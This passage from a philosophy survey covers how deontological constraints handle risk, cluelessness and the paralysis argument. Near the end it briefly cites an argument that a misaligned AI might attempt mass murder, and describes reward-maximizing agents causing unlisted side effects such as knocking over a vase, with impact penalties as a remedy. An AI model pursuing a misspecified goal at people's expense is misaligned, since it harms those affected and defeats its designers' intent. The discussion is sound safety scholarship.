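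Tarsney tries to show that a limit need not be arbitrary. He starts from a principle of rational choice called *stochastic dominance*. Call an option more *choiceworthy* the stronger the reasons for choosing it, given all the facts. One option stochastically dominates another if

1. for every level of choiceworthiness, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and
2. for some level, it is more likely to.

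Suppose you can have one of two tickets before someone tosses a fair coin. The first pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the second pays $2 if it lands tails.

| Ticket | Chance of at least $0 | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for heads | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| $2 for tails | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The second ticket dominates the first, even though the first would pay more if the coin landed heads. Tarsney argues that choosing a dominated option is never rational, because whatever advantage someone claims for it, the other option is at least as likely to be at least as good.

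An absolutist thinks that keeping a promise is more choiceworthy than any private pleasure, and that breaking one is less choiceworthy than any private disappointment. Tarsney represents these extremes as +∞ and −∞. Let p be the probability that there was a promise to paint the house. If there was none, suppose that going to the game is worth +20 and painting is worth +5. The chances of reaching each level are then as follows.

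| Option | At least −∞ | At least +5 | At least +20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1 | 1 | p | p |
| Game | 1 | 1 − p | 1 − p | 0 |

Painting does at least as well as going to the game in every column if p, the probability of a promise, is at least 0.5. It is then wrong to go to the game. If p is lower, neither option dominates. The limit falls to 0.4 if there is also a one-in-three chance that the home team will lose, which would make the game worse than painting.

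This is a real answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because the figure of 50 per cent follows from the absolutist's own ranking. It also has a precedent in Catholic moral theology, where *probabiliorism* permitted a morally risky act only if it was more likely than not to be innocent. But 50 per cent is far too high for serious constraints. It would not stop a judge from punishing a defendant with a 49 per cent chance of being innocent, and the limit is the same for killing as for a white lie. Tarsney accepts this, and says that dominance supplies only a minimum standard, to which deontologists may add stricter principles. Anyone who wants a limit of 5 per cent for killing still has to justify that figure.

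The derivation also relies on assigning a value of +∞ to complying with a constraint. This is plausible for keeping a promise, but less so for not killing someone. If sparing an innocent skier merely avoided a wrong and had only finite value, shooting could always turn out better than any result of sparing him, as long as he might be guilty, so dominance would never forbid the shot. Tarsney reports that agents who are also uncertain about other things that affect how choiceworthy their options are don't need this assumption, and that their limit may be far lower. But a defendant's protection would then depend partly on how uncertain the judge was about other things.

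### One choice or two?

Tarsney answers the two-skiers case with a principle he calls *Minimalism*. It applies the limit to each choice separately, and a combination of choices is permissible or not only because of the choices that make it up. He argues that constraints already apply to one choice at a time, since they forbid a person from lying now even if that lie would prevent them from telling five later. The rescuer faces two choices, each with a 4 per cent risk, so under Minimalism the rescuer may shoot both skiers.

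Tarsney thinks using one bullet makes no difference, because the rescuer still decides each skier's fate separately. He compares this to a machine with four buttons. One sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, another steals $1,000 from a company for charity, a third does both and the fourth does neither. Someone who presses the third button makes two choices with one movement.

This works only if the rescuer could have shot either skier alone. If he can only kill both or neither, he has one choice with a 7.84 per cent risk, and Minimalism forbids it. Whether he may fire the bullet thus depends on whether he could have fired a different one. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive, but argues that absolutists cannot avoid paying some such price. He asks them where they would stop in the following series:

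1. An agent may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.
2. A thousand agents may each take such a risk, with different people in danger.
3. One agent may take all 1,000 risks in the course of her life.
4. She may take them all at once, by pressing 1,000 buttons.
5. She may press a master button that does the same thing.
6. She may press it even if there are no separate buttons.
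7. She may press it even if exactly ten of the 1,000 targets are certain to be innocent.
8. She may press it even if she knows their names.

By the end, she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, but an absolutist must deny that this is permissible. Tarsney thinks step 6 is the least implausible place to stop, as Minimalism does. But the missing buttons make no difference to anyone the agent kills or saves, so stopping there looks more like the least bad option than a solution. People who think a constraint can be overridden when enough is at stake have less reason to stop at any step, since they may think saving 1,000 people for each one killed is enough to override it.

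### Vaccinating a town

Suppose the council now knows only that each of the 100,000 residents has a 0.005 per cent chance of dying from the vaccine, independently of the others, and not that exactly 5 will die. The average number of deaths is still 5. The chance of at least one death is 99.3 per cent, the same as the chance of punishing at least one innocent person in the 100,000 trials.

A constraint against killing people in order to use their bodies does not apply to these deaths. But if the constraint also covered killing that the council foresees but does not intend, the verdict would depend on how the council treated risk.

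| Rule | May the council vaccinate everyone? |
|---|---|
| No risk of killing is permissible | No |
| Only certain killing is forbidden | Yes |
| The limit applies to the whole programme | Only if t is above 99.3% |
| The limit applies to each person's risk | Yes, if t is above 0.005% |
| Minimalism | Yes, if t is above 0.005% and the council can decide for each resident separately |

If a nurse had to add up the risks she imposed, a limit of 5 per cent would make her stop after 1,025 injections. The council could avoid that by hiring 98 nurses, although doing so would not make the vaccine any safer. Minimalism has an equally strange result if the council can deliver the vaccine only through the water supply. The council would then face a single choice with a 99.3 per cent risk, so it could not go ahead even if every resident had agreed.

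The limit for each person gives the most sensible verdict here, and its weaknesses matter less than usual. A resident would need about 200 doses before the risks to her added up to 1 per cent, and the council is not spreading a risk over many people to spare one. If the council learned which 5 residents would die, their risk would rise to 100 per cent and the limit would rightly forbid vaccinating them.

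If everyone is equally exposed to both diseases, a resident's chance of dying from either disease or the vaccine is 0.112 per cent if the council does nothing, 0.036 per cent with isolation and 0.025 per cent with vaccination. As far as anyone can tell in advance, vaccination is therefore the safest of these three options for every resident, which is another reason to look at each resident's risk. Plasma would reduce the other residents' risk to 0.022 per cent, but only by raising the immune man's to 100 per cent.

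The decision will still harm the residents who die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about such cases among contractualists, who hold that the right rules are those nobody could reasonably reject. Some judge a rule by the prospects it gives each person beforehand, and others by what actually happens to each person. By the second standard, the residents killed by the vaccine have a strong complaint, but so does anyone killed by accident because of a new road or factory. A town that let every such complaint block a project could build almost nothing, so the council has good reason to judge the vaccine by each resident's prospects.

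## Constraints in expected-value calculations

A probability limit separates permissible acts from forbidden ones, but it gives an agent no reason to reduce a risk already below the limit. Some philosophers therefore build constraints into the calculation of expected value. If one can rank outcomes in which an agent breaks a constraint, as consequentializers claim, one might also give them a value and multiply it by their probability, but finding a value that works is difficult.

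### Infinite and lexical values

Assigning a value of −∞ to breaking an absolute constraint ensures that no finite benefit can make up for it, but it also gives every option with some chance of breaking the constraint an expected value of −∞. All these options are then equally permissible, which Lee-Stronach (2018) calls the Permissiveness Problem in *Morality Under Risk*. A council that valued killing at −∞ would be indifferent between draining the immune man and isolating the sick, because an ambulance might kill someone on the way to the isolation ward.

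*Lexical expected value* avoids infinite values by giving each outcome two finite ones, one for the constraint and one for everything else. The agent compares options by their expected value on the first, and uses the second only to break ties. In Lee-Stronach's example, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. She thinks no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death. The present limit encourages pedestrians to be careless, and a higher one would almost certainly make them careful.

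| Option | Chance that pedestrians are careless | Safety if careless | Safety if careful | Expected safety | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.1% | −1,000 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Keep the limit | 45% | −2 | 0 | −0.9 | −1 |

The official must keep the present limit, because −0.9 is better than −1. She would have to keep it even if raising it were worth a million units of satisfaction.

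Two options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of breaking a constraint, so the second value almost never affects the choice. If the council could reduce its chance of killing someone from one in a million to one in two million by closing every school and library, it would have to close them. Huemer warned that lexical theories could become absurdly demanding in this way. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) quotes Shelly Kagan's picture of people who follow such a rule, huddled in a corner and trying not to breathe too loudly.

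### Ignoring small probabilities

Lee-Stronach's solution is to leave sufficiently improbable possibilities out of the calculation. The cutoff depends on the stakes, the quality of the agent's information and the time she has. It is the one that would produce the highest expected moral value if she followed it as a rule. An official who investigated every conspiracy theory, for example, would make worse decisions about public safety.

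Under this test, the agent drops a possibility if it is much less probable than the most likely alternative, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With a cutoff of 1 to 99, the official ignores the chance that pedestrians will be careless at the higher speed, because the odds are 1 to 999. Raising the limit now scores 0 for safety and keeping it still scores −0.9, so she should raise it.

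The repair was meant to stop tiny differences in risk from overriding everything else, but it has reversed the ranking on safety itself. The higher limit is slightly worse for safety on average, and it ranks as safer only because the official ignores the disaster that makes it worse.

Barrington shows that the verdict of such a rule can also depend on how an agent divides up the possibilities. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray. If Boris's missile strays, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's strays, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 civilians in one and 101 in the other, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of being hit. If they ignore probabilities below 0.3 per cent, Doris may fire but Boris may not. Similarly, the vaccine has a 99.3 per cent chance of killing someone, but the council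 could ignore this risk by listing the death of each of the 100,000 residents as a separate possibility.

Lee-Stronach replies that we have to decide whether a moral theory applies to risks to particular people or to the risk that someone or other will die. He suggests that the first matters when a risk falls unfairly on one group, and the second when it affects everyone equally, as the vaccine's risk does. The council would then count the vaccine deaths. This is a reasonable answer for the council, but it does not help Doris, whose missile really could have two different results.

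Ignoring a possibility also means ignoring how probable it is and how bad it would be. In another of Barrington's examples, Gary ignores the small chance that his well-maintained car will kill someone on the way to work. He then has no reason to prefer a self-driving car that is even safer and no more expensive. He also has no reason to avoid a car that is just as unlikely to crash but would launch the world's nuclear weapons if it did.

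Lee-Stronach acknowledges that his justification for the cutoff depends on the agent's limitations. An agent who could handle very small probabilities without wasting time or making mistakes would have to take them into account, and would again face the problem Kagan raised.

### Benefits with a ceiling

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory, using a *bounded* model in which the combined value of lesser goods approaches a ceiling too low to outweigh a greater good. Suppose that saving a life is worth 10 and that curing any number of headaches is worth less than 10. Saving a life for certain is then better than curing any number of headaches. But if a donor could either cure 10,000 headaches, worth 5, or buy mosquito nets with a 1 per cent chance of saving a life, an expected value of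 0.1, she should cure the headaches. The model gives this result without ignoring any probability.

One can treat a constraint in the same way. Suppose that all the benefits of an act together are worth less than 100, and that killing a person for the use of his body costs 1,000. No benefit can then justify a certain killing. A probability p of killing him costs 1,000p, so a benefit worth B can justify the risk only if

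B ≥ 1,000p

Since B is always below 100, p must be below 10 per cent whatever is at stake. Smaller benefits can justify only smaller risks.

To apply this to plasma, the council needs a formula for the value of saving n lives, such as

B(n) = 100n ÷ (n + 50)

If the immune man might survive the procedure, and we ignore the wrong of seizing him, using his plasma to save 90 people is worth 9,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 64.3. Vaccination counts as saving a net 87 lives, because the vaccine deaths do not break this particular constraint.

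| Alternative to plasma | Value of the alternative | Extra value of plasma | Highest permissible risk to the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 64.3 | 6.4% |
| Isolation | 7,600 ÷ 126 ≈ 60.3 | 4.0 | 0.4% |
| Vaccination | 8,700 ÷ 137 ≈ 63.5 | 0.8 | 0.08% |

A procedure with a 4 per cent chance of killing him would be permissible if the council's only alternative were to do nothing, but not if it could isolate the sick or vaccinate. The model therefore protects him when there is a good alternative, without a separate rule about baselines. But the model does not determine the ceiling, the cost of killing or the 50 in the formula, so the percentages are only as reliable as the values chosen for them.

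### Choices near the ceiling

In this formula, the first life saved is worth about 2 and the ninetieth about 0.26, roughly an eighth as much. The value falls only because the total has to stay below 100, not because of anything about the ninetieth person.

The distortion grows with the size of the outbreak. If the outbreak were twenty times as large, vaccination would save 1,740 people and plasma 1,800. The extra value of plasma would be only 97.30 − 97.21 = 0.09, and the highest permissible risk to the man's life would fall from 0.08 per cent to 0.009 per cent. One would expect the permissible risk to rise, because plasma would save 60 more people than vaccination instead of 3.

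Barrington gives an example in which nobody breaks a constraint. Gary is now the president of a charity, and he will save 5 million lives just by turning up at work. He can drive his usual car or one that costs $1 more to use but removes enough carbon from the air to save one more life. He should obviously spend the dollar. But if the value of saving lives is already close to its ceiling, one more life may be worth less than a dollar.

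The council could avoid this problem by applying the formula only to the extra lives that plasma would save. Saving 60 more people would be worth 54.5 and would justify a risk of 5.5 per cent, while saving 3 more would justify only 0.6 per cent. This puts the two cases in the right order, but the council could get a different answer by splitting its decision. Suppose it treated the 90 patients in ten groups of nine and decided about each group separately. Saving nine people is worth 900 ÷ 59 ≈ 15.3, which justifies a risk of 1.5 per cent. After all ten groups, the man's total risk would be about 14 per cent, although the council could impose at most 6.4 per cent on him to save all 90 people at once.

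Lee-Stronach raises the same difficulty about a donor who can pay a charity in instalments. If each payment is valued on its own, paying in instalments is worth more than giving the same amount all at once. If earlier payments count as well, the value of today's donation depends on everything she has given before.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach gives a reason for having a ceiling. If each good adds the same amount to an act's value whatever else is true of the act, enough goods will outweigh any finite wrong. Someone who wants to combine constraints with expected value must therefore deny that goods add value independently. Lee-Stronach appeals to Kant's idea that the value of other goods depends on having a good will. On this view, doing wrong cancels some or all of the value of the good an act does.

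This could explain why lives saved by draining a man count for less than lives saved by other means, but not why a life should be worth less than a dollar to a charity president who is not wronging anyone.

### Barrington's filter

Barrington's own model, *filtered maximization*, keeps the constraint and the benefits apart. It gives each outcome a *duty value*, which measures how seriously the agent breaks her duties in that outcome. The agent then takes two steps:

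1. Work out the expected duty value of each act, and strike out every act that falls below a fixed minimum.
2. Choose the remaining act with the highest ordinary expected value.

Suppose a killing has a duty value of −10 million, a broken promise has one of −10,000, and the minimum allowed expected duty value is −1,000. The agent may take up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone and up to a 10 per cent chance of breaking a promise. The same minimum therefore sets a stricter limit on risk for the more serious duty. Ordinary value has no ceiling, so the president of the charity should spend his dollar.

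With these numbers, the filter would forbid the council to take the man's plasma if the procedure had more than a 0.01 per cent chance of killing him, even if everyone else in the town would otherwise die. At least in this simple form, the filter also adds up the risks to different people, so it could forbid killing the two skiers with one bullet while permitting a separate shot at each of them.

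*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives a different reason for training AI systems with absolute constraints. A system that attempted mass murder might have correctly calculated that this would maximise expected value, but it is more likely to be severely misaligned, meaning roughly that its goals are not the ones its designers intended. This is a good argument for a constraint as a safeguard against bad calculations, and it does not depend on the claim that killing would be wrong even if the calculation were correct.

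### Tenenbaum on risky acts

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects an assumption behind all of these models, that the way to account for risk in morality is to multiply a value by a probability. Multiplying makes sense for an investor, who wants as much money as possible and can compare expected returns. But a person who refuses to lie because lying is disrespectful is not trying to minimise total disrespect. It is also unclear whether a statement with a 10 per cent chance of being a lie expresses a tenth as much disrespect as a lie.

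Tenenbaum agrees that risk matters. A driver taking food to a famine may cross a field if children are very unlikely to be playing there, but not if they often run across it. He also agrees that making a forbidden act more dangerous cannot make it permissible. But neither point shows that one should multiply anything. In his view, a change in risk can change what kind of act the agent is performing, and different rules apply to different kinds:

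1. One may not kill.
2. One may not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good.
3. One may impose trivial risks on others to secure small goods.

These categories depend on more than probability. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that a man might be more likely to die as a passenger in his car than if Tenenbaum fired at him a few times from ten metres away. Even so, only the shooting would count as endangering the man.

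What an agent knows also affects which acts are open to him. Suppose a man remembers promising to do something for his wife but cannot remember what. He is slightly more likely to have promised to buy yogurt than anything else, but even that is unlikely. Under a rule of maximising expected promise-keeping, he should buy yogurt. Tenenbaum thinks he should find out what he promised. If he can't, he can no longer keep the promise intentionally, although he may owe his wife an apology or some other favour.

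Tenenbaum also accepts that a series of permissible acts can be wrong as a whole. Suppose a man takes his dog to work in a large company, where one unknown colleague is allergic to dogs. The colleague would be in danger only if she were stuck in a lift with the dog, which is so unlikely that it is permissible for the man to bring it. Then he becomes the lift attendant. Each trip is as safe as before, but if he brings the dog every day, the colleague will probably have a serious reaction eventually. In Tenenbaum's view, bringing the dog every day is a different act from bringing it once, and it can be wrong even if each trip would be permissible on its own.

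This fits how people ordinarily think about risk better than the numerical models do, but it gives the council less guidance. The council would have to decide whether a 1 per cent chance of killing the man counts as endangering him, and whether saving 3 more people is a very significant good. Tenenbaum accepts that the boundaries are vague. He also allows that an act may be wrong because a safer one would do just as well. But if a safer procedure would save fewer people, the council still has to decide how many lives a given reduction in risk is worth.

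### Reckless acts that harm nobody

Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man, the chamber is empty, and the man never finds out. In an expected-value calculation, the act is wrong because it could have killed him. But if his death is the only bad outcome, nothing was wrong with the actual outcome. Many people would say the player still wronged him.

One reply is that the player acted wrongly given the evidence, just as Jill would have if she had prescribed drug B and happened to cure John. This explains why the act was wrong, but not why the sleeping man in particular has a complaint.

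A defender of expected value can count the player's gamble with the man's life as part of the outcome. The empty chamber might then be worth −10 instead of 0. This accounts for the man's complaint, but before putting a number in the table, someone has to decide how bad it is to take such a risk. The formula cannot supply that judgment, so the defender has to answer Tenenbaum's question about the act itself.

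Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central principles of simple decision theory should not put deontologists off, even though they look like consequentialist reasoning. But he wants a version that suits deontology. He criticises several earlier theories for leaving no room for acts that go beyond duty, or for permission to do less than the best.

An example of Tenenbaum's shows why a deontological theory cannot rank options by giving each a single score. Many deontologists think a person may skip dinner to save one stranger, and may also go to dinner instead of saving two. If two options are both permissible only when their scores are equal, dinner has the same score as saving one person and the same score as saving two. Saving one and saving two then have equal scores, but a person who is going to save someone may not save one when she could save two. A deontological theory therefore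 has to distinguish reasons that *require* an act from reasons that merely *justify* it.

### Fair practices

Sven Ove Hansson rejects expected value as a test of acceptable risk. He asks instead whether exposing a person to a risk is part of a fair social practice that works to her advantage. Drivers put each other in danger, but each also benefits from being able to drive. A factory that poisons a village's air and gives the villagers nothing in return would fail the test, however large its profits. Vaccination seems to pass because the residents who bear its risk also receive its protection, but taking the immune man's plasma seems to fail because he gets nothing from it.

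Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson does not say what makes a risk part of such a practice. This matters in the plasma case. Suppose the council had adopted a policy of draining whoever turned out to be immune, before anyone knew who that was. The outbreak and the second disease would kill 22 people and the policy would kill one, so each resident's chance of dying would be 0.023 per cent, compared with 0.025 per cent under vaccination. At that point, the policy would therefore have been to everyone's advantage, including the immune man's.

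### Prospects or actual harm?

The same calculation is a problem for contractualists who judge a rule by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. They reason that a person's complaint against a rule should be weaker if the rule is less likely to harm her. Other contractualists object that if a rule is certain to kill someone, that person's complaint should not be weaker merely because nobody yet knows who that will be.

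Tenenbaum has a case that supports the objection. A man wants to drive to a shop to buy running shoes, but officials tell him that driving will release a virus that spreads around the world. At any given moment, exactly one person is not immune to it. Within an hour, the virus will almost certainly reach someone while he is not immune and kill him. Each person's risk is only about 1 in 7 billion, far too small to stop anyone from giving a friend a lift to the shop. Yet it would clearly be wrong for the man to drive. Tenenbaum argues that the wrong of imposing a risk comes from the harm it may cause. If the harm occurs, it will have a particular victim, and the driver could have foreseen that there would be one.

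Judging rules by the harm that someone will suffer does not necessarily count against vaccination. Vaccination will kill some residents, but under isolation others will die who would have survived with vaccination, and their loss is just as great. A contractualist who compares only the largest individual losses would find them equal and have to decide by the number of deaths or by the difference between doing and allowing harm.

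The two standards differ more when the benefits are small. Suppose a vaccine would spare every resident a week-long cold but would kill one person in 100,000 on average. A resident might reasonably accept it based on her own prospects, since people take similar risks for convenience. It is harder to justify based on what will happen, because one person will probably die to spare others a cold, and no individual's cold is as bad as a death. It seems best to let each resident decide for herself whether to take it. The people whom the virus might kill have no such choice and get nothing in return, which may be why their prospects do so little to justify the trip to the shop.

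Contractualists who judge by prospects also have to say when to measure them. If they measure them when the council acts, the immune man faces certain death and has as strong a complaint as anyone could. The council might try to avoid this complaint by voting on the policy before testing anyone, when every resident stood to gain. The best answer is that seizing a particular man later would also need justifying. He would be certain to die, and he could object to being seized whatever his prospects were when the council voted.

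## Side effects that cannot be foreseen or listed

Every calculation so far has started from a list of each option's possible effects, but no real list is complete. Some effects are too far in the future to foresee. Others could be foreseen, but nobody thought to list them.

### Lenman's argument

James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that unforeseeable effects leave consequentialists with no guidance. His main examples are *identity-affecting* acts, which change who will ever exist. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) explain in *The paralysis argument* that a delay of a few milliseconds probably changes which of about 200 million sperm fertilises an egg. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, and one of them may conceive a child that evening. Whoever is born as a result will affect other people's journeys for a lifetime, so the changes multiply with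 each generation.

Lenman's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of an act's consequences are remote and unknowable. The foreseeable ones are "a drop in the ocean", as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* put it.
2. Nobody therefore has any idea which act has the best consequences.
3. An adequate moral theory must be able to guide people.
4. Consequentialism is therefore not an adequate moral theory.

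G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart assumed that an act's effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks in *Cluelessness* that this is wrong even for an act as trivial as helping an old lady across the road. If the delay this causes changes which child someone conceives, the difference between the two possible children's lives will matter far more than the help.

Remote gains and losses are also unlikely to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 remote effects, each equally likely to save one life or end one, they will produce a net gain or loss of about 80 lives on average. An act that visibly saves one life therefore has only about an even chance of having the better consequences overall. Greaves accepts this conclusion about actual consequences.

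### When the unknowns cancel in expectation

Expected value fares better. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb does. If the two stories are equally probable, they don't change the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. Greaves calls such cases *simple cluelessness*. If all the council's ignorance were of this kind, vaccination would still be 11 lives better than isolation in expectation.

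Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. The chance that it is red seems to be a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if you list every colour.

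Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. Statisticians often start from a neutral assumption of this kind when they interpret medical trials, and few people would ignore a trial for that reason. The two stories about the dictator are also exact mirror images, unlike the ways of dividing up the colours. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes more to Lenman, accepting that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that practical rationality as a whole would collapse without it.

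Other replies question how much an agent needs to know. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to follow strategies based on them. *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (Dorsey 2012) compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about knowledge, which does not show that there is no real world. The comparison defends consequentialism as a criterion of rightness, much as Bales's argument did, but it does not help the council choose.

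### When the evidence points both ways

In *complex cluelessness*, an agent has some reason to think that one act's remote effects will be much better than another's, and some reason to think that they will be much worse. These reasons are not symmetrical, and the agent has no clear way to weigh them against each other.

Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The usual estimate of its value counts how many young children the nets save. Those children will grow up and many will have children of their own, while lower child mortality may lead other parents to have fewer. The resulting change in population could be good or bad, and it could matter more than the lives the estimate counts. Outside funding may also make governments less likely to provide good health care themselves. Assigning equal probabilities to good and bad overall effects would be arbitrary,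 because the arguments on each side have nothing in common.

The council may be in a similar position. If its vaccine kills 5 people, residents may refuse the next one. If it visibly stops an outbreak, they may trust the health service more. Either effect could change the number of deaths by more than the 11 that separate vaccination from isolation.

One response is to choose the most reasonable probabilities one can and maximise expected value as usual. Another is to use *imprecise* probabilities, which represent an agent's opinion as a set of probability assignments. Suppose donating to the charity has an expected value of +10 on one reasonable assignment and −5 on another, and keeping the money is worth 0 on both. Greaves considers three rules for such cases.

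| Rule | Donating | Keeping the money |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal: an act is wrong only if some alternative is better on every assignment | Permissible | Permissible |
| Restrictive: an act is wrong if some alternative is better on any assignment | Wrong | Wrong |
| Supervaluational: there is no fact of the matter when the assignments disagree | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. Under the liberal rule, the donor would be like Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good meals when it could have picked either. But she also notes that most people are not paralysed when they choose careers or decide whether to have children, even though their evidence is just as mixed. The discomfort may therefore reflect donors' psychology.

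The liberal rule is the easiest to satisfy, but it can permit too much. If the remote effects of fighting the outbreak could be bad enough on some reasonable assignment, the rule allows the council to do nothing and let 112 people die. The council can avoid this result by settling on a single assignment, though another council with the same evidence could settle on a different one.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The distinction does look unstable, since someone who thought long enough about helping the old lady might find a weak reason to expect good or bad remote effects.

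Some altruists respond by supporting projects that aim directly at the distant future, such as preventing human extinction. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that this is not a promising way to avoid complex cluelessness, because the results of serious attempts to shape the long-term future are inherently hard to predict, which makes them prone to backfire.

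### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that remote effects cause even more trouble for people who accept the doctrine of doing and allowing. These people cannot rely on unknown harms and benefits to cancel, because they give the harms more weight. The argument has six premises:

1. Almost any ordinary act will cause many remote deaths and other harms, and will also bring about many remote benefits. The agent has no reason to expect more harm, or more benefit, if she acts than if she stays still.
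2. The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing an equal harm.
3. The reason against doing harm is also stronger than the reason for conferring an equal benefit.
4. The reason for conferring a benefit is not much stronger, if at all, than the reason for allowing an equal benefit to happen.
5. If the agent stays as still as possible, she merely allows most of the remote effects.
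6. The remote effects matter so much that they outweigh any benefit the agent can foresee.

It follows that she should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and present the argument as a reason to doubt its moral assumptions.

Suppose that killing counts twice as much as letting die, and that an agent expects 100 remote deaths and 100 remote rescues whatever she does. If she goes shopping, the deaths count as killings, and the remote effects score 100 − (2 × 100) = −100. If she stays at home, the deaths count as letting die, and the remote effects score 100 − 100 = 0. The shopping trip would have to do as much good as saving 100 lives to make up the difference.

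The same point holds without a weight. Suppose rolling a pair of magic dice earns you $1, and also saves a life if the total is below average or kills someone if it is not. Most people who accept a constraint against killing would refuse to roll, even though, as far as they know, the roll is as likely to save someone as to kill someone.

### Which premise to deny

The obvious reply is that remote benefits are as likely as remote harms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, one answer is that doing good does not have the special importance that doing harm has. A critic could deny this, and with it the fourth premise, by claiming that conferring a benefit is better than allowing one by as much as doing harm is worse than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen test this claim with a case in which you have a single vial of medicine. You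 can use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five whom you cannot reach. You should clearly let the five be saved, which would be hard to explain if benefits mattered much more when you conferred them yourself.

Lenman holds that agents should normally disregard effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. On this view, the sixth premise is false because remote effects have no weight. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that "unforeseeable" would have to mean that an effect's probability is below some threshold. They object that a chance small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be too large to ignore when a million are. Barrington makes a similar objection to ignoring small probabilities.

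Other replies reject the first premise by denying that the agent does the remote harm. Quinn suggested that his doctrine might not cover harms that are remote from what we do and more directly due to other people's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will murder civilians with them and could buy them elsewhere. The trader has a part in the murders, so another person's choice does not always relieve an agent of responsibility. But the trader knows what the weapons are for, unlike the shopper, who knows nothing about a crash in the next century.

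Woollard's analysis might also help the shopper. On this analysis, an agent does harm only if every link in the sequence is of the right kind, and a sequence lasting centuries probably includes one of the wrong kind. But suppose an illusionist shows you a box containing millions of unknown mechanisms and tells you that a certain audience member will die if you press its button. If you press it, you kill her, even though you don't know what the links are.

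The first premise may overstate the number of victims because of the *non-identity problem*. If harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, an act cannot normally harm people who owe their existence to it. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many deontologists reject this definition of harm. They add that most of the people whom a new driver runs over would have existed anyway, and they expect this to remain true for hundreds or thousands of years.

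The fifth premise is weaker than it looks, because a person can do harm by keeping still, like the man in Bennett's example who stays sitting on someone's chest. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they are not fully confident that their argument requires stillness. If it doesn't, they think it would require something almost as bad, such as living without plans or intentions.

The most promising reply limits the second premise. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores the view that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it if, judged beforehand, the agent's behaviour does not increase anyone's risk of harm. A trip to the supermarket will change who dies in car crashes a century from now, but nobody can identify anyone it makes more likely to die in one. An ordinary drive also slightly increases the risk to pedestrians on the route, so the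 view seems to need a separate test for remote effects. Tenenbaum's shopper, who releases a deadly virus by driving, would fail that test because he adds a tiny risk to everyone's life.

MacAskill and Mogensen criticise a similar reply with an example from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Every resident would be safer with the ambulance, yet buying it seems wrong. A defender of Unruh's view could answer that the ambulance will at some point head towards a particular pedestrian, who is then almost certain to be hit. The shopper, by contrast, could never have known of any danger she was creating for her remote victims.

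If this answer works, it also lets the council treat vaccination and seizing the immune man differently, which no single weight on killing could do. Vaccination leaves every resident with a lower risk of death than isolation or doing nothing, so the 5 deaths it causes would count the same as deaths the council allowed. Seizing the immune man would raise his risk of death to 100 per cent, so the constraint would protect him in full.

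MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to limit the sixth premise so that remote effects cannot outweigh the foreseeable good of an act meant to improve the distant future, because that good may be just as large. It would then be permissible to work on preventing pandemics that could end humanity, but not to buy milk, unless buying it helps with that work. They accept that this makes morality extremely demanding, but point out that consequentialism already is. Friederich's warning about backfiring makes limiting the premise this way risky, since it depends on being able to tell which projects improve the distant future.

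### Penalties for unlisted side effects

A more manageable problem arises when an effect is foreseeable but missing from the objective. Designers of artificial agents often face this problem because they commonly train a program to maximise a *reward*, a score they define, and preserving anything the score leaves out earns no reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way.

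The designer cannot list every vase, but can penalise change in general:

penalised score = reward − λ × d(outcome, baseline)

Here d measures how far the outcome differs from a baseline, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the program began. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would have been if the program had done nothing.

Suppose the council lets a program run a small hospital ward for two days. Ana will die on the second day unless the program treats her on the first. Ben has recovered and is about to go home. The program earns 10 points for treating Ana and loses 2 for each patient whose final condition or location differs from the baseline.

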